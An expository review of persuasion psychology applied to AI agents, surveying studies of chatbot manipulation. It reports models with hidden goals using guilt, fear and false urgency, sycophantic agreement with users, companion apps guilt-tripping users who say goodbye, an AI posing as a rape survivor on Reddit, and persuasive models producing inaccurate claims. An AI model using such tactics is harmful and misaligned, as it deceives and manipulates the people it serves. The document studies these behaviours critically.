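The Heuristic-Systematic Model also describes a quick and a careful way of judging a message. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015) defines heuristic processing as applying rules learned from experience, such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness", and systematic processing as trying to understand all the available information. People prefer to save effort, so they start with the shortcuts. They think systematically only if they are able to and the shortcuts leave them less confident than they want to be. A resident may attend a morning session simply because "the physiotherapist recommends it", but she would probably want to know more before a hip operation.

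*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) tested the basic idea on students who read an interview with a university administrator. He made himself likeable or unlikeable by praising or disparaging undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a change such as a new academic calendar. Students who expected to discuss the same issue later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, regardless of whether he was likeable. Students who expected to discuss a different issue were influenced by his likeability but not by the number of arguments.

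In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, Petty and Cacioppo describe a continuum along which cues gradually lose influence as people think more. Chaiken and Ledgerwood therefore overstate the difference when they say the model treats its two routes as mutually exclusive. The Heuristic-Systematic Model has no trade-off between the two kinds of processing, so both can operate at full strength. Their effects can add up, careful thought can override the shortcut, or the shortcut can bias the careful thought.

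A 1994 experiment by Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran found all three. Participants read a description of a new telephone answering machine, supposedly from either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or a shop's promotional pamphlet. Those who thought their opinion hardly mattered judged the machine by the source. Those who thought it mattered a lot went by the arguments when these clearly contradicted the source's reputation, and by both when the two agreed. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source also affected what these readers thought of them, so they thought more favourably about the same description if it seemed to come from the magazine.

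Careful thinking is therefore not a complete defence against manipulation by a false cue. If a chatbot pretends to have medical training, the pretence may influence even a user who thinks hard about its advice, especially when the advice is ambiguous.

### One route instead of two

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that there is only one kind of persuasion. In their Unimodel, people always reason from evidence to a conclusion, using a general belief that connects the two. Suppose Dr Smith, an environmental specialist, says that the coolant freon destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. A listener who believes that anything harmful to the ozone layer should be banned can draw the conclusion from Dr Smith's argument. Another listener, who has no view about the ozone layer but believes that experts are right, can draw the same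 conclusion from the fact that Dr Smith is an expert. In the older models, these listeners are persuaded by different routes, but in the Unimodel both are applying a general belief to a piece of evidence.

Kruglanski and Thompson compare cues and arguments to a painkiller sold as caplets and as tablets. A given caplet may contain a larger dose than a given tablet, but the shape doesn't affect how the drug works. Likewise, a given cue may be shorter or simpler than a given argument, and a tired or uninterested person will take in only simple evidence. Once experimenters make cues and arguments equally long, complex and relevant, motivation and ability should affect both in the same way.

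The older experiments unintentionally give this view some support. Chaiken used the number of arguments to vary the content of the message, whereas Petty and Cacioppo's diagram of their model lists the number of arguments among the peripheral cues. If an AI writes 300 words per reply, that length therefore doesn't show which route it is persuading by. However, *Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion* concludes that the Unimodel explains nothing about persuasion that the Elaboration Likelihood Model cannot, and that distinguishing the processes helps to predict when and how attitudes change.

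The Unimodel makes it easy to see that a cue can be dishonest in the same way as an argument. An impostor's white coat and a made-up statistic about strokes both supply false evidence. But the model has no test for good evidence, because it counts as evidence whatever the listener believes is relevant. If she believes that a robot with a deep voice must know about medicine, its voice is evidence for her.

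### Why the peripheral route is not the manipulative one

Persuasion cannot be equated with influence through the central route, or manipulation with influence through the peripheral one. That equation is close to the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, and it has the advantage that psychologists know how to measure how much people think. But it fails if there are two routes, and it also fails if Kruglanski and Thompson are right that there is only one.

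A patient who takes a tablet because a competent doctor recommends it is using a mental shortcut, but nobody has mistreated her. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe defends such shortcuts in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, arguing that nobody can think everything through and that relying on credible people is arguably rational in a world of specialists. Following other people can also be rational, as when a traveller who is late for a train and doesn't know the platform heads for the tunnel everyone else is entering. Shortcuts sometimes lead people astray, but so does careful thinking, and O'Keefe points out that it would not be sensible to deliberate as long over a candy bar as over a career.

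People can also use the same shortcut well or badly. In a 1998 experiment by Peter Darke and colleagues, students learned that 80% of their fellow students supported, or opposed, a new exam. The figure came from a poll of either ten students or a thousand. Students whom the exam would affect gave more weight to the larger poll, while the others gave both polls equal weight. A robot that mentions what "everybody else" is doing could therefore help by saying how many people that is.

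Manipulation can also take the central route. Suppose a robot tells a resident who used to teach mathematics that people who attend physiotherapy are half as likely to die within a year. She asks where the number comes from, thinks about it and decides to go. The number is correct, but the sickest residents cannot attend, so it is poor evidence of what exercise does. The misleading statistic persuades her because she elaborates on it thoroughly.

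The Elaboration Likelihood Model does not rule this out. Petty and Cacioppo write that even someone who seeks the truth impartially may fail to find it. They also mention that researchers can choose topics on which it is possible to construct strong arguments, "even if that requires fabricating information". Their prediction about lasting attitudes implies that a false belief the resident has thought through carefully should outlast one she accepted because of the robot's pleasant voice.

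The term "strong argument" can mislead. O'Keefe explains that researchers test messages in advance and call an argument strong if it produces mostly favourable thoughts in people who consider it carefully, without applying any independent standard of good reasoning. He examined the messages and found that the "strong" ones did contain better arguments, with more relevant evidence, for example. He thinks this is the most plausible explanation of why they worked. This gives some reason for optimism about careful listeners, but these experiments cannot show that sound arguments are more persuasive than unsound ones.

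Equating the central route with legitimate persuasion and the peripheral route with manipulation can even get a case backwards. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement with riders in majestic mountain scenery. For teenagers who smoke to impress their friends, the rugged image is relevant information about the brand, so it can persuade them by the central route. For a non-smoker over fifty, it is just a pleasant cue. The advertisement would then count as legitimate persuasion of the teenagers and manipulation of the older non-smoker, although most people would worry more about the teenagers.

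These models are more promising for identifying when a persuader has deliberately made it harder for someone to think. An agent that brings up an expensive subscription when a user is exhausted, or hurries her past the terms, is reducing her ability to elaborate. This seems more objectionable than giving a busy person a short, accurate summary, even if both people end up relying on a shortcut. But the models only identify the interference, not whether it is wrong. Playing music to distract a child during an injection also interferes with thinking, and few would object.

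### Seven principles, available to machines

The psychologist Robert Cialdini took a different approach and studied what professional persuaders do. Rhoads and Cialdini explain in *The Business of Influence* that people whose living depends on getting others to say yes keep the methods that work, teach them to their trainees and drop the rest. Cialdini therefore spent time among salespeople and fundraisers to see which methods had survived. This process selects for methods that work, whether or not they are honest, as did the training that taught the companion chatbot to flatter.

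He first described six principles and later added unity. Most of the examples below come from Cialdini (2001), in *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion*.

- **Reciprocity:** people return favours. An American veterans' charity raised the response to its letters from 18% to 35% by enclosing personalised address labels.
- **Consistency:** people try to act in line with what they have already said or done, particularly if they did it publicly and voluntarily.
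- **Social proof:** people follow others like themselves. Householders in South Carolina were more likely to give to a charity the longer the list of neighbours who had already given.
- **Liking:** people agree to requests from those they like. At Tupperware parties, guests' fondness for the hostess counted twice as much in their purchases as their opinion of the products.
- **Authority:** people defer to experts.
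- **Scarcity:** people want what is hard to get. Rhoads and Cialdini report that students in Florida rated their cafeteria's food more highly after a fire had closed part of the building.
- **Unity:** people say yes to those with whom they share an identity, such as a family or a home town.

These responses matter for AI agents only if machines can also prompt them. In his persuasive technology framework, which Vonschallen and colleagues summarise, B. J. Fogg argues that computers can act as persuasive social actors. When a machine uses language, displays emotion or plays a role such as coach, people respond socially and to some extent automatically. It can then persuade by praising them, doing them favours or seeming similar to them.

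Nearly any shared experience a robot claims is invented. A nurse who tells a resident that she also grew up by the sea may be telling the truth, but a robot did not grow up anywhere. The norm of reciprocity also fits machines poorly. Rhoads and Cialdini explain that the norm protects whoever gives first from losing out. A robot that fetches a cup of tea loses nothing, yet the resident may still feel that she owes it something.

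Cialdini has an ethical test for the principles. He says persuaders should ask whether a principle is already present in the situation, so that they can "simply uncover it", or whether they have to manufacture it (Medical Xpress, 2017). He calls people who bring in false versions "smugglers of influence".

The test works well for authority. Cialdini once advised a hospital where stroke patients kept giving up their exercises after they went home. The patients knew about their doctors' qualifications but little about their physiotherapists', so he had the staff hang their diplomas on the therapy room walls. He reports that compliance with the exercises rose by 34%, though this was consulting work rather than a controlled experiment, so something else may have contributed. The method was honest because the physiotherapists really were experts. A chatbot that said "speaking as a physiotherapist"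 would be claiming authority it does not have.

Scarcity works in the same way. Telling the resident that seven of the exercise group's eight places are taken gives her useful information if it is true, but a robot that announces every morning that one place is left is lying to her. The temptation to lie is greater with praise, because praise can work without being accurate. Cialdini cites an experiment in which men thought most highly of someone who flattered them constantly, even when the comments were untrue.

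Even for Cialdini, honest content isn't always enough. Selling Power (2010), a magazine for salespeople, describes sellers who truthfully mention a well-known user of the product, but at a point in the sale where this becomes coercive. The good persuader, whom Cialdini calls a "sleuth", also considers timing and context. This is sensible, but it leaves persuaders to decide for themselves when the timing is wrong. The robot also passes the test when it truthfully says "Everybody else on your floor is going" because the resident's file says that she conforms, since the social proof is real and the robot has merely uncovered it.

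### Small requests and odd prices

Some techniques are hard to judge because everything the persuader says can be true. In the foot-in-the-door technique, for example, the persuader makes a small request and then a larger one. Cialdini describes an Israeli study in which researchers asked half the residents of an apartment complex to sign a petition for a recreation centre for disabled people, and almost all of them did. Two weeks later, collectors asked everyone in the complex for money for the same cause. A little more than half of the residents who had not been asked to sign gave something, compared with 92% of those who had signed. Since nearly everyone who was asked to sign did so, the difference cannot simply be that the more generous residents chose to sign.

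A robot could use the technique by asking the resident only to walk down to the therapy room and then, once she is there, to try a single exercise. Each request is genuine, and she can refuse it. A good physiotherapist might do the same, because small steps build strength and confidence. The sequence raises suspicion because the robot may have made the first request only so that refusing the second would feel inconsistent. Telling her the plan would help, but an observer who heard only the two requests could not tell which purpose they served.

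Commitment can also make people less responsive to reasons. In a 1955 experiment that Cialdini describes, students estimated the length of some lines and then saw evidence that they might be wrong. Those who had written down their estimates, signed them and handed them in were by far the most reluctant to change their minds. Cialdini recommends getting commitments in writing for this kind of effect. This reluctance is useful to someone who has decided to exercise and fears she will waver, but harmful to someone whose first decision was a mistake.

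Asking people whether they feel tricked does not settle the matter either. The door-in-the-face technique starts with a request so large that almost everyone refuses, then makes a smaller one. Rhoads and Cialdini report that 17% of passers-by agreed to take a group of young offenders to the zoo, but 50% did so after first refusing to counsel one for two hours a week for at least two years. They conclude that people do not feel tricked, partly on the basis of an experiment in which pairs bargained over $15 and one member of each pair was working with the researchers. He got the most money when he demanded $10 and then came down to $8, and the people he did this with were also more satisfied and felt more strongly that they had dictated the terms. Rhoads and Cialdini present this as good news for the technique, but it could equally be a warning that people may feel most in control when someone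 is steering them.

Disrupt-then-reframe is harder to defend. Barbara Davis and Eric Knowles described it in 1999, using sellers who went door to door with packs of cards. The seller said that a pack cost 300 pennies, explained that this was three dollars, and added that it was a bargain. The price is correct, and the customer can work it out in a second. Davis and Knowles's explanation is that the odd wording briefly occupies the attention she would otherwise use to think of objections, and the seller then supplies a favourable way of seeing the offer. Quoting the price in pennies serves only to confuse, whereas a small first step can be useful in itself, such as by getting the resident used to the therapy room. Although only three dollars are at stake, the technique therefore comes close to what people mean by bypassing reason.

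### Recognising a persuasion attempt

The theories so far mostly leave out what people know about persuasion itself. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with them. Friestad and Wright call the persuader the "agent" (they had salespeople and advertisers in mind, not software) and the other party the target. Each knows something about the other, the topic, and how persuasion works. Vonschallen and colleagues use the model's account of what the persuader knows as a starting point for the KPM.

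Recognising a tactic changes what it means to the target. A shopper who reads "only two left" may at first think about how popular the shoes are. Once she learns that shops use such messages to hurry people, she starts to think about why the shop is telling her this. She may trust the shop less, buy elsewhere, or buy the shoes anyway because she likes them. A user who learns that her companion chatbot praises everybody may reinterpret its compliments in the same way.

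An AI agent and the person it talks to can have very unequal amounts of this knowledge. The care-home robot can draw on the resident's file and on whatever its training text contained about persuasion, while she may not know about the file or who wrote the robot's instructions. She has dealt with salesmen all her life, but much of what she learned concerns human motives such as commission, which a robot doesn't earn.

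Recognising a tactic is also different from recognising manipulation. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) define persuasion knowledge as people's familiarity with common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve. Those assumptions may be wrong, so a suspicious user might reject sound advice. Most research has linked persuasion knowledge to suspicion, but *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which drawing on this knowledge made a persuader more credible. This makes sense, since someone who knows the usual tricks can also notice when a seller is not using them. Experiments can test whether warnings help people make such judgements about AI.

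### Pushing back

People sometimes resist persuasion because they feel it threatens their freedom. Psychologists call this reactance, and Sharon and Jack Brehm set out the evidence for it in a 1981 book. Cialdini gives the example of a boss who presses an employee to donate to a political candidate. The Brehms' data suggest that the employee might vote for the candidate's opponent, just to express resentment.

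Reactance is an unreliable sign of manipulation because it responds to pressure that people notice. A doctor who bluntly and correctly tells a patient that he must stop smoking may provoke it, while a well-disguised foot-in-the-door request will not. The guilt reply to the care-home resident could provoke it too. A designer who wants her to attend could then have the robot tell her truthfully that she may stop whenever she likes, which respects her freedom, or have it hide the pressure better. Either change may reduce reactance, so low resistance does not show that the robot has treated her well.

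Models of how people accept persuasive machines have the same problem. The Technology Acceptance Model predicts whether people will adopt a technology from how useful and easy to use they think it is. According to Vonschallen and colleagues, one version for persuasive technology adds credibility, and another, for persuasive robots, uses trust and liking to predict compliance and reactance. One robot might earn a care home resident's trust by admitting that it does not know whether the exercises will help her knee, while another might gain it by pretending to remember her late husband. If she trusts and likes both robots equally, the model for persuasive robots predicts the same compliance. Like the other theories, it helps explain how influence works, but deciding which robot the care home may use requires a further standard, such as a rule against deceiving residents or one of the philosophers'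 accounts of manipulation.

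## How often do conversational agents manipulate, and do warnings help?

A person's trust in a robot does not show whether it has treated them well, so researchers who study manipulation can instead count the manipulative tactics in an agent's replies or measure how much people's beliefs and choices change after a conversation. Recent experiments do both, and the two measures are less closely related than one might expect.

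### Counting tactics and measuring effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind (March 2026), defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The researchers say manipulation always involves process harm, meaning harm in how the person is influenced, but causes outcome harm only if it works and the new belief or action is bad for the person.

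The researchers measure process harm and outcome harm separately. For process harm, they measure the model's propensity, which is how many of its replies contain at least one of eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning another group, making the user doubt the people and institutions around her, making her doubt her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. As a proxy for outcome harm, they measure efficacy, which is how much more often people change their beliefs or act on them after talking to the model than after reading about the topic without AI. The care-home robot's guilt reply would count as a tactic, and its reply about the other residents probably would too, but flattery would not because it is not on the list.

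The nine experiments covered public policy, investment and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The model was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since superseded. It always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. One version also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and the other had instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. A third group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to an AI. Everyone rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after, and then had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

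In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was instructed to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it had only the hidden goal. In conversations with simulated users, 22.3% of replies contained one when the model had only the hidden goal, compared with 1.9% when it was instructed to help the user decide. So having a goal seems to be enough to produce some guilt trips and scaremongering. A care home that instructs its robot to get residents to physiotherapy also gives it a goal, though that goal need not be hidden.

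Using more tactics did not reliably increase persuasion. The table shows what share of the people who initially opposed the position being argued had come to agree with it by the end.

| Topic | Cards, no AI | AI with hidden goal | AI with hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

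On policy, the instructions more than tripled the rate of tactics, but the three-point increase in persuasion could easily be due to chance. The same is true of investment, although there the manipulative version was somewhat better at strengthening views people already held.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to shift in the model's direction in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations are weak, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. The model may also have used guilt mostly with people who were already resisting it.

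The counts are rough because another language model did the counting. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human labellers only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones. Experts who reviewed a few of the hard cases agreed with it only slightly more often than chance. Such disagreement is unsurprising if philosophers cannot agree on whether a given guilt trip is manipulative, but it means a figure like 8.8% depends a good deal on who or what does the labelling.

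### The results on health

In the health experiments, participants picked a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and compared two invented supplements, while the model argued for one of them. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% of them groggy the next morning. The other took an hour or more and had few side effects.

The DeepMind researchers conclude that the AI was least effective in this domain. When given only a hidden goal, the AI did worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had (50% versus 58%). The manipulative version won over more opponents than the cards did, but neither version detectably changed what people did. About a tenth of each group gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, and about a fifth asked to see a health adviser.

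This should not reassure a hospital much. The researchers suggest that safety training on health topics made the model stick closely to the text it had received. Participants found it repetitive and rated it less knowledgeable and helpful than participants in the other domains did. A model that talked more freely might have done better. The health cards were also unusually strong competition. The policy cards summarised arguments, but the health cards used a form of social proof, with enthusiastic or disappointed reviews from an imaginary focus group, such as a user who was "out cold in 15 minutes".

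Health was also the only topic on which the instructions to manipulate clearly helped the model change people's minds, with 55% switching instead of 41%. The finding that tactics and effects do not go together therefore rests mainly on the policy and investment results. It is hard to say what made the difference on health, because the two versions differed in their instructions about honesty as well as tactics, and the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations.

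Results from one country may not apply in another. Indian participants were less likely than British and American ones to strengthen their preference for a supplement, but more likely to commit money to it. These results also don't measure harm in the ordinary sense. The supplements did not exist, so nobody could take the wrong one, and it would be unethical to seriously harm people in an experiment.

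### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Shen and colleagues studied conversations closer to the ones people have at home. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced, for advice on questions such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps work. The model had a harmful hidden incentive for some participants, a benign one for others, and none for the rest. With a harmful incentive, it might steer someone who asked about investing towards believing that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. In both groups with a hidden incentive, the model's instructions also suggested tactics.

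Giving the adviser a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone moved towards the harmful belief. Shen and colleagues also report an average belief change of about 16 points out of 100, but that figure counts movement in either direction and includes people whose adviser had no hidden incentive. The median change was close to zero when direction was taken into account.

They then ran several existing automated tests for deception and manipulation on all the conversations. The scores had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs moved, except for a plain rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which had a correlation of only 0.14. Shen and colleagues conclude that the tests classify language but do not predict behaviour. They made the comparison mainly with the size of the change, regardless of direction. This is an odd way to measure manipulation, since someone who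 reacts against a guilt trip counts the same as someone who gives in to it. Still, a company that screens its chatbot's output with such tests should not assume that they catch the conversations that change people's minds.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the change in a person's rating directly. They gave four models each transcript and the person's first rating, and asked for the second one. The correlations between predicted and actual changes were between 0.38 and 0.46. GPT-4o, the best of the four, had a typical error of 20 points. Predicting the average change for everybody would have been nearly as accurate, since the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22. Adding each person's age, personality and values did not consistently help.

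### Persuasion nobody asked for

Both of these studies instructed the model to push for something. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, studied what models do without such instructions. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, turned each into a question, and simulated 6,000 conversations between five AI models and users who were argumentative, upset, curious and so on. Another model then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. It found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of the most popular human comments on the same posts.

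This does not mean that chatbots manipulate people in almost every reply. The most common technique by far was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of replies, and rational persuasion consists of giving people reasons. Some others, such as encouragement, are harmless in most settings. Poungpeth and colleagues say that the presence of a technique does not show that a message persuades anyone, and the users were simulated, so there was nobody to persuade.

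The differences between settings are more informative than the total. In conversations about mental health, 53% of replies contained encouragement, against 20% overall. Most people would want encouragement from a friend, but Poungpeth and colleagues worry that it could validate harmful beliefs or discourage someone from seeking professional help. When they told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies using techniques that invite the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. An operator who instructs an agent to persuade may therefore lose these valuable invitations to reflect, even if the agent uses no recognised manipulative tactic.

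Human commenters relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that people therefore lean towards the peripheral route to persuasion and language models towards the central one. But a reply can be labelled a "logical appeal" because of its form, even if its logic is unsound or its facts are wrong. In one of their examples, a chatbot tells a depressed student that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%, citing an unnamed "recent survey".

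### More facts, more of them false

The largest experiments on the subject checked such facts. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 language models instructed to change the person's mind on a political issue. Hackenburg also led the later contest between AI and professional canvassers.

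The experimenters randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions for how to persuade. Most used strategies from theories of persuasion, such as telling stories or reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values. The most successful instruction was to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing did worse than the bare instruction. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average, which gives little support to the fear that AI will persuade mainly by exploiting personal data. But that result concerns political arguments between strangers. A user's tendency to conform may matter more when an agent is asking her to do something.

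The study also tested training for persuasion. A separate model predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change. For openly available models, this added 2.3 points.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts and evidence, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Choosing replies for their predicted effect also lowered accuracy, but only by about 2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

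Nobody had told these models to lie. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information in a further test, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. They therefore think the falsehoods are probably a by-product of producing so many claims and are not what persuades people. Such falsehoods are hard to classify in the philosophers' debate. They serve no plan to deceive, so an account that requires an intention to manipulate excludes them. Klenk's account seems to fit better, at least where the software chose each reply for its predicted effect, regardless of whether it was true.

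Companies have since replaced all of these models, and a test of one version may reveal little about the next, even when both have the same name. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the two versions were the same size and differed only in their later training.

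### Agreement and goodbyes

An agent can also influence people by telling them they are right. The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that "your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable" and that the park should have provided bins.

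*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the main study of how sycophancy affects ordinary users, found that across 11 models, AI approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. An earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

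The researchers also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version and half to one that did not simply take their side. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic version thought themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its model on users' ratings may therefore be rewarding sycophancy.

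As the 2025 version of the paper describes them, the experiments had no group that went without AI, so part of the difference may come from the other version of the AI making people more contrite. Participants reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. "Dependence" in the title refers to greater trust and a stated willingness to come back, not an inability to manage without a chatbot.

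In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps. In about four out of ten cases, the app replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they were about to miss something. In experiments, such replies increased people's engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. Participants stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Some of the extra messages were presumably complaints, so a company that measured users' interest only by counting messages would overestimate it.

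This seems to be among the clearest evidence of manipulation in products people already use. The person has said he wants to stop, and the reply gives him no good reason to change his mind. A robot that sounded hurt when a resident said "no thank you" would be doing much the same thing.

### Does it help to tell people?

Openness is one possible remedy for hidden influence. In a notorious case from late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, without telling its users. In some comments the AI claimed personal experience, and it posed as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor in separate comments. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and after protests the researchers decided not to publish their results.

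The users did not know that the writer was a machine, and they also believed false stories about who the writer was. A label saying "written by AI" would have exposed both deceptions, because a machine cannot have survived a rape. But most AI persuasion does not depend on a false identity, and labels seem to have little effect when it doesn't. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages on policy questions. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive. This makes sense if readers respond to the arguments, which the label does not change. Readers learn from the label who wrote the message, but not what the message is meant to achieve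 or whether its facts are right.

Warnings about the persuasion itself look more promising. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains of research on forewarning people and on "inoculation", which prepares them to resist arguments they will meet later. The meta-analysis found modest benefits of roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. But disclosure can also backfire, and the paper points to research in which advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest sometimes made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

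Smith and colleagues built a chat window that points out manipulation as it happens. After the agent's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be affecting the user, and the hidden incentive it may serve. An early version also had a panel listing every tactic so far, but people who tried that version found the panel overwhelming and mostly ignored it.

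In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, fast model that had been instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. Without the warnings, people moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale. With the warnings, people moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The warnings also made people trust the agent's intentions much less, but their intention to follow its advice fell less sharply.

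This is a large effect, but it is less clear what the warnings taught people. Every participant talked to a manipulative agent, so someone who stopped believing anything the chatbot said would have looked like a success. Smith and colleagues did not test the warnings with an honest agent or attach any of the tags to harmless replies. A resident who learned to distrust everything her robot said would not be misled by the invented stroke figure, but she might also ignore a correct reminder to take her tablets. General trust in AI had fallen in both groups by the end of the study, after the researchers revealed the deception.

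Seeing the warnings did not make people confrontational either. They carried on the conversation without resistance in about 40% of their messages, disputed what the agent said in 28%, and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. People who more often carried on without resistance also tended to move further towards the harmful belief, but the experimenters did not assign how people responded, so those who argued back may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

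The greatest obstacle to using such warnings is knowing when the agent is manipulating. In the experiment, the agent wrote down its tactic and its hidden incentive before each reply, and the warnings were based on that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed with each other only moderately, while a language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly more than by chance. A company could base warnings for its users on the instructions it wrote for the agent, but a company that had hidden a harmful incentive in those instructions would be the least likely to do so.

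## How does the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model work?

Warnings help only if a person or software can recognise manipulation after the agent has produced it. Vonschallen and colleagues focus instead on the information the agent uses to produce its words. Nobody can fully predict what a generative agent will say, but the same is true of people, whom psychologists study by changing their situation and observing what they do. The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model (KPM) applies this approach to agents. Researchers would change what an agent knows, observe how it then tries to persuade, and measure how people respond.

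Earlier experiments on persuasive robots mostly measured how people reacted to messages the researchers had chosen. A generative agent writes its own messages, so researchers also need to find out why it gave a resident a compliment and whether it would have done so without the resident's file.

The KPM describes a chain in which an agent's knowledge shapes its persuasive behaviour, which in turn shapes the user's response. A surrounding layer, called context, covers everything else that could affect the result, from the agent's looks to the difficulty of the task. The model normally describes a single attempt at persuasion, but researchers can apply it to successive attempts to follow a longer conversation. It doesn't cover users who try to persuade the agent, or conversations among several people.

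### What the agent knows

Vonschallen and colleagues took their idea of an agent's knowledge from older "knowledge-based systems", in which software drew conclusions from facts and rules that programmers had written down. In the KPM, "knowledge" also includes embedded knowledge, which nobody wrote down for the agent.

Self-knowledge is information about the agent's own role, personality, abilities and limits. A prompt can give a model a profile on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as high extraversion and low neuroticism, or even on the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Vonschallen and colleagues consider assertiveness particularly relevant to persuasion, and describe an assertive agent as one that presses its will but stays polite. Friestad and Wright's model has no counterpart to self-knowledge, presumably because human persuaders already know who they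 are. Some self-knowledge, such as "You are assertive", is really an instruction that becomes true only if the model follows it, while "You cannot call a doctor" is a fact about the robot that the robot can get wrong.

User-knowledge is information about the person the agent is talking to, including their personality, preferences, emotions and expertise. The agent may have it beforehand, from a file, or pick it up during the conversation, so it can still gain user-knowledge after an operator deletes the file. In *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues describe a participant who asked a chat agent to consider their age. The agent had no file on this person, but it replied that age was of course important and tailored its next suggestion.

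Context-knowledge is everything else the agent knows about the situation, including the topic, the physical surroundings and ways of persuading people. It covers things as different as the timetable of a therapy room and a list of guilt-tripping techniques. Knowing how to persuade can be harmless or even beneficial. Vonschallen and colleagues give the example of a teaching agent that knows how to foster a student's own interest in learning.

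Context-knowledge is different from the context layer, despite the similar names. The KPM lists conformity as a user attribute in the context layer because a resident's tendency to conform may affect how she responds whether or not the robot knows about it. Information about that tendency becomes user-knowledge when somebody puts it in the robot's prompt. An operator who wants to protect her can delete that information from the prompt but can't remove the tendency itself.

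### From knowledge to behaviour

The KPM divides an agent's persuasive behaviour into the content of its messages (message characteristics) and the way it presents them (message delivery). Message characteristics include length, the number and quality of arguments, and strategies such as the foot-in-the-door technique. Clearly describing what will happen if the listener follows the advice can improve an argument. Delivery matters most for robots and avatars, which can use their voice, gaze, gestures and facial expressions. Earlier experiments found that robots persuaded better when they smiled at people who did well and frowned at people who did badly.

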